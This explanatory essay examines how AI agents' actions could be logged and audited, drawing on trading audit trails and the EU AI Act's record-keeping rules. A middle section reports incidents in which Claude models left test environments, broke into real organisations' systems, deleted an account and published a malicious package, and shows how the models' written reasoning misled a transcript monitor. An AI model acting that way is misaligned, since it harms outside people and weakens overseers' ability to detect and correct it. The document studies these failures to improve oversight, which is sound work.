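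*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that omissions of the second kind matter a great deal. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. But even a complete log of system events can miss the causes of many serious failures, which come from confusion about who was supposed to do what or from an assigned supervisor who did not really supervise.

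### Who holds which part

If the model runs on its developer's computers, those computers receive the instruction and the results of each tool call and produce the reasoning and the requests, so the developer could store most of the log in the example. The developer might not know that Ruiz approved the payment, because the office's software may handle approvals without sending them to the model. Some contracts also require the developer to delete customers' data quickly. If the office runs a downloadable model on its own machines, the developer receives none of this data.

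The business that deploys the agent knows which employee gave the instruction, what permissions the agent had and who approved what. It may lack the agent's full reasoning, since several developers give customers only a summary. The bank has the best evidence of the payment itself, but it may see only a request from the business's account, with no sign that an agent sent it.

The CAT uses shared order identifiers to join records like these, and researchers have proposed similar identifiers for agents. Existing technical standards are more limited. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes common names for events such as model calls and tool use. By default, it leaves out the content of instructions and replies because they may be sensitive. Developers who follow it would label a tool call the same way, but they would not have to keep the text that explains the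 call.

### The EU's logging rules

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, and all three apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically over its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring of the system by its provider after sale and by its deployer during use. A provider is the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. A deployer is the business or public body that uses it.

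The article lists specific contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. For all other systems, as aai-institute's *Record-keeping* explains, the provider has to decide what to record based on the system's purpose and risks. By comparison, EU rules prescribe 51 fields for an exchange's record of an order.

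Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

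Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on another company's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain. The software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The model's developer is neither, so Articles 19 and 26(6) do not oblige it to keep the model's reasoning, even if no one else has a copy. If the supermarket's copy of the log is on the software company's servers, the software company probably has to keep it. The two companies would be wise to settle in their contract who keeps the log.

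Authorities can obtain these logs from the provider by making a reasoned request under Article 21, but they do not receive them routinely. EU authorities obtain exchanges' order records in a similar way.

### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the third-party summary *EU AI Act FAQ*, the Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on its purpose, not on whether it acts by itself.

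An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first is by being part of a product covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I of the Act. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. An Annex III system can still fall outside the category if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile people.

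An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that writes software or pays plumbers would not, although it could do a lot of damage. The same general-purpose agent could be high-risk or not, depending on what its provider says it is for.

Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the rules. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), if one agent gathers facts about applicants and passes them to a system that ranks the applicants, the draft counts the two as a single high-risk system. This is sensible because an error by the first agent could lead to someone being denied a job.

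The logging rules were originally due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules, including those on logs, for Annex III uses |
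| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in Annex I products |

As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require anyone to keep an agent's log. Some other parts already apply, according to the regularly updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced general-purpose models, but the unit that would evaluate them has 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports.

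### Source code as a last resort

The AI Act also covers regulators' access to source code, the issue that caused Regulation AT to fail in the United States. Article 74(13), as published in the European Commission's *Article 74*, lets a market surveillance authority see the source code of a high-risk system if the authority makes a reasoned request and needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's technical requirements. The authority must also have already tried testing or auditing the system using the provider's data and documentation, or have found those methods insufficient.

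Unlike the CFTC under its first proposal, the EU authority has to start with the documentation and the data used to train and test the system before turning to the code. A separate paragraph of the law gives it access to these materials where relevant and necessary. This order makes sense for an agent, since its code may do little more than pass text between a model and some tools. An authority investigating the plumber's payments could learn from the code that the software repeats a request after an error, but it would need the log to learn that the software did so at 10:02:53.

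If a bank uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the national financial supervisor normally oversees it. The people who read trading firms' self-assessments may therefore also read the logs of credit-scoring agents.

### Rules elsewhere

The main US state laws on advanced AI (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) centre on developers' safety frameworks and on reporting serious incidents. They don't require developers to record each action an agent takes. A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so in practice these laws rely on logs whose design they leave to developers.

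China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but it predates AI agents and concerns network security. Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026.

Financial regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. FINRA's 2026 oversight report creates no new duty, but it suggests that brokers consider how to track their agents' actions and decisions, and it mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs. ESMA's expectations on AI in trading likewise build on the controls and self-assessments that firms already have. When a broker's agent places an order, it still generates the usual order records, even if the broker doesn't keep a log of how the agent made the decision.

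### Four break-ins and how they came to light

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own security tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

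All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, the company noticed a set that its first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident. Anthropic described all four in September:

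| Model | What it did | Runs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine, changed settings and read one person's information | 1 | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted an account | 4 | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a leaked password or key to enter a security firm's database | 1 | 24 July |
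| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems after its target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company | 1 | 24 July |

The first incident dates from January 2026 and took more than six months to find. The other three date from April at the earliest, three to four months before the search. The company contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Only the malicious package was detected at the time. Mythos 5 had published it on a public registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it.

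The company used these logs to detect misconduct, in the strict sense that nobody had suspected these particular runs before the search. But nobody had read the logs until a competitor's announcement gave the company a reason to look. Similarly, the regulator in India turned to Jane Street's trading records after a lawsuit in New York.

The January case also shows how short the AI Act's six-month minimum is. The minimum would not have applied to a security test of an unreleased model. If it had, and the company had kept the log only as long as required, it could have deleted it by August.

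Once someone did read the transcripts, they were very informative. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the three the company studied most closely contained 1,329 to 2,074 actions each. In the Mythos 5 run, investigators could see that the model reached the internet at action 30, settled on its plan by about action 70 and published the package around action 1,400. They could also work out whom to notify. They were less able to tell how the models' actions had affected others. It is hard to determine from the transcript alone whether the internal research model did any harm, much as the office in the earlier example needs the bank's records to know what the plumber received.

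### Searching 481 million transcripts

The company then searched far more widely, covering other kinds of tests, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The second used Claude to review whatever the first had flagged. The table includes a separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body:

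| Review | Examined | Flagged for closer review | Serious problems found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 141,006 runs | Not given | 6 runs, in 3 incidents |
| Anthropic, wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 9.2 million | 7 runs, in 4 incidents |
| AISI | 43 runs | Not given | 9 runs |

The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It flagged about 1.9% of transcripts, and roughly one in 1.3 million of those flagged belonged to one of the incidents. Checking the flagged transcripts by hand at 15 minutes each, the time assumed earlier for a broker's alert, would have taken 2.3 million hours, or about 1,150 years of full-time work for one person. A search on this scale depends on another AI to do most of the reading, and if that AI misses something, there will be no record of the miss.

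The ratios are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. The July review covered security tests in which the model might have reached the internet, while most of the 481 million transcripts came from settings where this kind of incident was much less likely.

AISI's rate is far higher because its tests were unusually risky. Its staff deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August, five days after the first three incidents became public.

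The first search failed for much the same reason that JPMorgan's surveillance did. The records existed, but the AI agent the company used to find the relevant ones overlooked some.

Developers also review how customers use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and influence campaigns. The company shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Brokers do something fairly similar when they report suspicious clients, except that they have a legal duty to look for suspicious activity.

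### Would a check at the time have stopped the models?

Anthropic later replayed the first three incidents through a safeguard from its coding product. The safeguard checks each action before the agent takes it, much like a pre-trade control. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, which the company thinks would have been enough to stop the harm. But it would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

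Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) sets out the changes the company had made since the first disclosure. The company has built monitors specifically to catch models leaving their test environments, and reports that these detect the incidents reliably. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because the developers knew what they were looking for.

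### Does the written reasoning explain the action?

Unlike an order record, an agent's log often seems to include the reason for an action, because the model writes out its reasoning before acting. In July, the company took this reasoning largely at face value. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the company concluded that the model believed this and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures (failures to train the model to behave as intended).

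In September it withdrew that interpretation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

For part of the new evidence, researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of the time. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but during the task it nearly always dismissed or ignored it.

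The researchers also ran experiments that would be impossible with an order audit trail. They cut the log at a chosen point, changed a detail, let the model continue from there many times and counted how often it took each action. For example, if a model acts as it does because it has inferred that its surroundings are simulated, adding evidence that they are real should change its behaviour.

Mythos 5's stated belief about whether its target was real had some influence on what it did, but much less than its reasoning implied. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the researchers added a line saying that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the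 original route.

Opus 4.7's reasoning was a better guide. It acknowledged that the target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. This table shows how often it acted against the target when researchers changed what it saw:

| Change to the log | Runs in which it acted against the target |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | About 67% |
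| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | About 23% |
| Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is roughly what one would expect if the model's behavior depended on permission and not on whether the company was real. Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. Even so, the reasoning left out something important, because the question of permission came up in only 1.5% of reruns.

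For the internal research model, the researchers wrote the beginning of the reasoning themselves. The model stopped its attack every time they wrote that the company was real, and never when they wrote that everything was simulated. This shows that written reasoning can steer what a model does next, but not that the reasoning a model writes unprompted gives its real reasons.

The company also used tools designed to interpret a model's internal activity. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and the company regards this evidence as weak. These results all come from one developer's models in an unusual kind of task, where reasoning that suggests a simulation is often correct. AI graders also did much of the classification, so the comparisons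 are more reliable than the individual percentages.

The finding with the most practical importance for logs is that a model's written reasoning can either mislead or help a monitor that reads transcripts after the event. When the monitor read the whole Mythos 5 log, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it had caused harm, since nothing in the tool calls or results revealed the harm.

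## Which trading rules would work for AI agent logs

Trading rules depend on conditions that often don't hold for AI agents. Exchanges accept only a few kinds of order, a licensed firm is responsible for each order, and the exchange keeps its own record. An agent can do almost anything a computer user can, anyone may be running it, and its operator may hold the only log.

### An agent buys 400 chairs

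Suppose a café company tells its purchasing agent to buy 400 chairs for no more than €20,000. The company runs the agent's software, which calls a model running on its developer's computers. The agent chooses a supplier, emails it about delivery and asks a second agent, run by a checking firm, to confirm the supplier's bank details. The agent then pays, but the money goes to a fraudster and the chairs never arrive.

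In the table, everyone is supposed to record T58, the shared identifier for the task, and the agent creates T58-1 for the part it delegates.

| Record | Kept by | Event | Identifiers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café company | Manager orders 400 chairs, limit €20,000 | T58 | 10:00:00 |
| 2 | Developer | Model compares three quotes and picks a supplier | T58, D31 | 10:01:12 |
| 3 | Email service | Message goes to the supplier | T58, M77 | 10:01:40 |
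| 4 | Café company | Agent asks the checking firm for the bank details | T58, T58-1 | 10:06:05 |
| 5 | Checking firm | Second agent receives a request | V12 | 10:06:06 |
| 6 | Checking firm | Second agent reads a web page and returns an account number | V12 | 10:06:31 |
| 7 | Café company | Agent receives the account number | T58, T58-1 | 10:06:32 |
| 8 | Bank | Pays €18,400 to that account | T58, P90 | 10:06:35 |

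Neither the bank nor the email service has a record of both the payment and the email. With T58, an investigator can start from the payment and find the manager's instruction, the model's reasoning and the message to the supplier.

The chain breaks at record 5, where the checking firm's software gave the request its own code and discarded T58-1. The investigator can still learn from record 4 which firm to ask. If the firm handled 3,000 requests that day, it has to find the right one by its time and the supplier's name. If the second agent had passed the job to a third running on somebody's laptop, the checking firm's log might contain only an internet address, and the investigator might be unable to trace the job any further. The cause of the loss, a web page that the fraudster had altered, is in record 6, which a search for T58 would not find.

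### Identifiers

Identifiers work in trading because exchanges can require them. Much of the thinking about equivalents for AI agents comes from Alan Chan and his co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, and called for more research on all three before any of them became compulsory.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the identifier in more detail. One part identifies the system and another identifies the instance, which is roughly one session with one user. The system's part changes when the underlying model changes, and a retrained system's new identifier links back to the old one. EU trading rules give firms more freedom to decide when a changed algorithm counts as a new one.

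An ID can also link an agent to any agents it creates. In the paper's example, a user's agent creates several others through different AI companies and has them make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each agent's ID with the call record, so the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably do this with internet addresses too, but more slowly.

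Ordinary login systems are less suited to tracing agents' activity. OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to an account, issues a separate token for each service. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such a token cannot link an agent's activity at one service to its activity at another, or connect an agent to other agents it created.

No exchange can require identifiers for everything an agent does, but banks and telephone companies can require them for some things. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with large payments and with services that let agents contact people. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank see that an agent made a purchase, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues,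 2026), a report for the Australian government. On an ordinary website, an agent can often avoid showing an identifier by clicking through the pages as a person would.

An identifier is of limited use unless it leads to someone who can answer for the agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents taking economically significant actions carry credentials from a legal register, and that businesses dealing with them be required to check those credentials. As with a credit card, a business could confirm that the credential is valid, but only the issuer would know whose it is unless a legal order compelled disclosure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal for tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a number, and the next also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy.

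A general register could turn out like the EU's list of algorithmic trading firms, which gave supervisors little information once nearly every professional firm was on it. Checking an agent's credentials when it acts is more promising. A rule could require banks that accept an agent's payment above a set amount to record an identifier that leads to a legally responsible person or company. This would also help with a problem raised in *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce. Money-laundering rules assume that account holders are human, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the account. If the law always requires a person or company to be legally responsible for the agent, the customer in the example is still the café company.

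### A format for open-ended actions

The EU can prescribe the fields of an order record because every order has a price, a quantity and a side (buy or sell), and a four-letter code is enough to describe a cancellation. But many agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer, so the log entry "command run" could mean that the agent listed some files or that it deleted a customer database.

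The practical answer is to standardise the fields that describe each action and leave the format of its content, such as the actual command, message or web page, free. The standard fields would hold the time, the agent's identifier, the person or company it acts for, the tool, the system it acted on and whether the action succeeded. A few common actions with legal consequences, such as payments, could have fully standard records, much like trading orders.

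*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These records would not necessarily show what the agent was permitted to do at the time. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner mistakenly authorises it to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. To determine who was at fault, an investigator needs to know which limit the agent relied on and when it last checked.

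Some industries will need to log more. US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit, and those reasons must be accurate even if an AI model made the decision. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) concludes that any agent involved in such decisions needs a log from which the lender can reconstruct the reasons. Storing the model's written explanation may not be enough, given how badly Claude Mythos 5's reasoning explained its actions. The lender should also keep the applicant's data as the agent saw it, so that somebody can rerun the decision with one fact changed.

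Separating the outside of a record from its contents also helps in deciding how long to keep each. Some harm emerges slowly, and Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only across many companies and years. A company could keep the outside of its records for five years, as EU exchanges keep order data, and delete most of the contents after one. It could then no longer explain older decisions, but would still know that they took place and which agent made them.

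### Clocks

Clock rules would be the easiest to copy, and agents need only a loose version because their steps usually take seconds, while high-frequency orders may be only microseconds apart.

In the chair purchase, the café company received the account number three seconds before the bank paid, so the order of these events would be certain even if each clock were wrong by up to a second. The order would be clear even without timestamps, because the agent could not have paid into the account before it had the number. Agents that trade on an exchange would still have to meet the exchange's rules.

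### Linking logs across companies

The CAT can join a broker's record to an exchange's because both must report the same identifier, and an operator sends mismatches back for correction. AI agent logs have no such operator. Reid and colleagues call the result a "broken attribution chain", in which each organisation has logged its own agents but nobody can join the logs.

One proposal is for organisations that share an environment, such as an online marketplace, to agree on common identities and on how to combine their logs. Each organisation signs its own part cryptographically so that it cannot later deny having made the record, although the signature doesn't prove that the recorded action took place. Different suppliers of agent software may still adopt incompatible standards, and no institution is clearly responsible for making them work together.

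The open internet doesn't even have a marketplace to write the rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping the trail coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. In the example, the café company runs that software. It could require the checking firm by contract to keep T58-1, but it would have no contract with an unknown third agent.

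The law could require only that any business whose agent accepts a task with an identifier store that identifier beside its own and pass it on with any part of the task it delegates. This would have repaired record 5 without anyone sending their logs to a central database.

Engineers are beginning to work on the technical side. In November 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a session on tracing what agents do and on whose behalf. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and a draft charter for a working group. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents came up repeatedly at the wider meeting, though internet engineers have worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades.

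### When the operator holds the only copy

If a trader deletes an order from the firm's records, the exchange still has a copy. Similarly, the bank has a record of the café company's payment. But if an agent deletes files on the company's own server, the company's log may be the only evidence, and the agent may be able to edit that log. The US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026).

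One method is to chain the records together. Each record gets a fingerprint, a number calculated from its content and the previous record's fingerprint. Here is a toy version for a log of payments, in which the fingerprint is the last two digits of 7 × (previous fingerprint + amount):

| Payment | Fingerprint | If someone changes €480 to €48 |
|---|---|---|
| €123 | 7 × (0 + 123) = 861, so 61 | 61 |
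| €480 | 7 × (61 + 480) = 3,787, so 87 | 7 × (61 + 48) = 763, so 63 |
| €35 | 7 × (87 + 35) = 854, so 54 | 7 × (63 + 35) = 686, so 86 |

The change alters every later fingerprint. If the company has already given an outsider the final fingerprint, 54, the outsider can tell that someone has changed the log. Real systems use fingerprints so long that nobody can feasibly create a false record with a matching one.

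The method protects only records that exist, so it doesn't help when an operator never logs an action. A separate record held by someone with different interests is better protection. An auditor could compare the number of payments in the bank's records with the number in the café company's log. A similar comparison would have exposed JPMorgan's surveillance gap.

### People who run their own models

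US law requires a broker that gives clients access to an exchange to keep its risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control". *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) applies this requirement to trading agents. The paper proposes software that checks mathematically whether an agent's order respects the broker's limits and blocks the order if it does not. The broker can do this no matter who built the agent, because the order has to pass through the broker's systems.

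Most of what agents do does not pass through such a gatekeeper. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without logs, identifiers or a licence. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments and ask for proof of identifiers and logs. This would miss people running agents on a few machines at home. It would also let a handful of companies watch much of what society does with computers, which may be worse than leaving those deployments unlogged.

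It is more reasonable to put duties on the services an agent needs to cause serious harm. A fraudster can run a private model without a log but still needs a bank account to receive the money. Victims and other businesses can also supply some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues propose that they file incident reports about agents that no company monitors, though a report about an anonymous agent may give investigators few leads.

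Even where a gatekeeper exists, it may try to leave responsibility with the customer. Brokers began connecting customers' AI agents to their platforms in early 2026. According to Adoni's *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026), the US broker Robinhood says customers are solely responsible for how they build their agents and what the agents do. Adoni expects future rules to leave firms with some of the liability. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that the controls missing from the academic trading agents it examined are already compulsory for trading algorithms. But according to the paper, no known public guide translates these duties into controls an auditor could check in an agent.

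### A duty to read the logs

Many market abuse investigations start with reports from firms and exchanges. This happens because the law requires firms to look for abuse, regulators can fine those that don't, and an exchange may report what a broker has ignored. AI agents' logs can prompt investigations in the same way only if somebody reads them, as Anthropic's late discovery of its models' break-ins showed.

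A developer that runs the model is often best placed to monitor agents, because it can see similar behaviour across many customers. Chan and colleagues point out that software can check an agent's actions as they happen without storing them, which would suit customers who don't want a log. Such checks work best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted tools. They would miss a pattern that emerges over weeks unless the developer kept some records.

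Deciding what a company should look for is harder, because the law defines spoofing but no statute could list everything an agent might do wrong. A duty to report "anything suspicious" would probably lead companies to file many weak reports to protect themselves. It would be better to start with a short list of reportable behavior, which could include agents entering other people's systems without permission, exceeding a spending limit, disabling their own controls or concealing what they have done.

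Companies should also have to test whether their reviews work. A model's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in one incident and helped it in another, so a reviewer should examine the model's actions both with and without the reasoning.

Developers have an obvious reason not to report their own failures. Chan and colleagues mention confidential reporting, as in aviation, which helps an industry learn but does little to hold anyone responsible. The chance that a bank or a victim will report the incident first gives developers a stronger incentive to report it themselves.

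### Code, settings and model versions

The CFTC's attempt to get easier access to source code failed, and an investigator would learn even less from an agent's code than from a trading firm's. It would be more useful to preserve everything needed to run the agent again: the model version, instructions, settings, list of tools and inputs.

If the checking firm has kept all this, an investigator could have it run the second agent 100 times with the altered web page and 100 times with the genuine one. If the agent returned the fraudster's account number 90 times with the altered page and never with the genuine one, the altered page was almost certainly the cause.

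A business that rents a model cannot preserve it, so the developer would have to. The developer would keep retired versions in working order for as long as its customers must keep the contents of their logs. Investigators could then ask the developer to rerun a decision under supervision, without taking a copy of the model. That would avoid much of the dispute over Regulation AT, although keeping every minor version of a large model would be expensive.

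### Objections to mandatory logs

Surveillance is the most serious objection. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of people's activities, information about the agents becomes information about their users. They suggest limiting authorities' access by level, starting with statistics, then records without names, and finally identifiable logs, which would be released only for a compelling reason. Removing names protects people less in agent logs than in the CAT. Without a name, an order to buy 500 shares reveals little about the buyer, but the text of an email to a doctor may still identify the patient.

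Identifiers can also expose people. Companies could use a long-lived ID to follow an agent from one service to another, as they use cookies to follow people between websites. Using a new ID for each task would prevent much of this tracking. An intermediary would keep the record linking each ID to the user, as a card issuer does with credit card numbers.

Storage would be a small part of the cost. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, each with 50 steps of ten kilobytes, they produce 500 gigabytes of logs a day, or about 91 terabytes over six months. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing those logs costs about $1,800 a month. Having people read all of them would cost far more, so a duty to review the logs has to let AI do most of the reading, with people checking a sample.

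Companies will also say that their logs contain trade secrets, such as the prices a supplier offered or the instructions that make an agent work well. Keeping the logs on the company's own computers rather than in a central database, and releasing only the parts relevant to a particular investigation, would address most of this concern. Wherever it is stored, a complete log is a tempting target for thieves because it may contain the whole task, the model's reasoning and personal data the agent retrieved, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns.

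Small developers could struggle with rules that large companies can follow easily. Chan and colleagues suggest applying some duties only to businesses above a certain size, and funding free software for identifiers. They take as their example Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. But an exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, since a two-person company's agent can empty a bank account as fast as a large company's. India's threshold for retail traders, which depends on their rate of orders, is a better precedent. For agents, the threshold could depend on how much money they may spend or whose systems they can change.

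A subtler problem is that an agent with a valid identifier might receive more trust than it deserves. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from a certificate. If someone steals an agent's identifier, an innocent user may get the blame, so Chan and colleagues say investigators should not rely on IDs alone. Regulators could also test logs by having an agent perform 100 known actions and counting how many appear in the log.

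### Three designs

These rules could fit into systems with very different amounts of central control. In the least centralized system, companies keep logs and produce them on request, as EU exchanges do with order records. A stricter system also requires companies to review the logs and report misconduct. In a third, companies send their logs to a central database like the CAT.

| | Logs on request | Duty to review and report | Central database |
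|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Needs a complaint, leak or accident first | Can start cases, but mostly within one company's data | Can reveal patterns across companies, if analysts can interpret the records |
| Cost | Mainly storage and retrieval | Adds reviewers, software and tests | Adds reporting, conversion to one format and a large central system |
| Privacy | Contents stay with the company until a specific request | The company reads more private material | An authority or its contractor holds everyone's material |

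Suppose the fraudster in the example tricks the agents of twelve companies into paying the same account from twelve different banks. If logs are only available on request, an investigation starts when a victim complains, and the logs then help to find the altered web page and perhaps the other victims. If developers have a duty to review logs, a developer whose model all twelve companies use might notice that their agents keep paying the same new account. But if each company uses a different developer, each developer sees only one ordinary payment. The bank that receives the money could still notice the pattern, but if the fraudster spread the money over several accounts, only someone with a wider view of the payments would see it. Spoofers exploit the same weakness when they split their orders between brokers.

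Some harm can't be detected from any single agent's log. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Sellers' agents in an online marketplace could likewise settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Each agent's log would show it responding sensibly to the others' prices. But the marketplace, like an exchange, has its own record of every price and sale, and could search that record for suspicious patterns across agents.

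A central database of everything agents do would be the wrong thing to copy from finance. The CAT covers only one kind of activity, yet the SEC has reopened its design over concerns about cost, privacy, civil liberties and security. Agents' logs would be harder to standardize and far more intrusive. They would also take up more space, since one transcript may be thousands of times longer than an order record.

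Narrow collections make more sense. A marketplace could monitor the agents that trade on it, and banks could pool the amounts, times and destination accounts of agents' payments, without the conversations behind them. For everything else, it is probably best to have businesses keep logs for agents that can spend money or change other people's systems, and to require the larger operators, and developers that run models for others, to review those logs. Review would add considerably to the cost of storage, but a rule that only requires companies to keep logs would mostly help investigators who already know what they are looking for.
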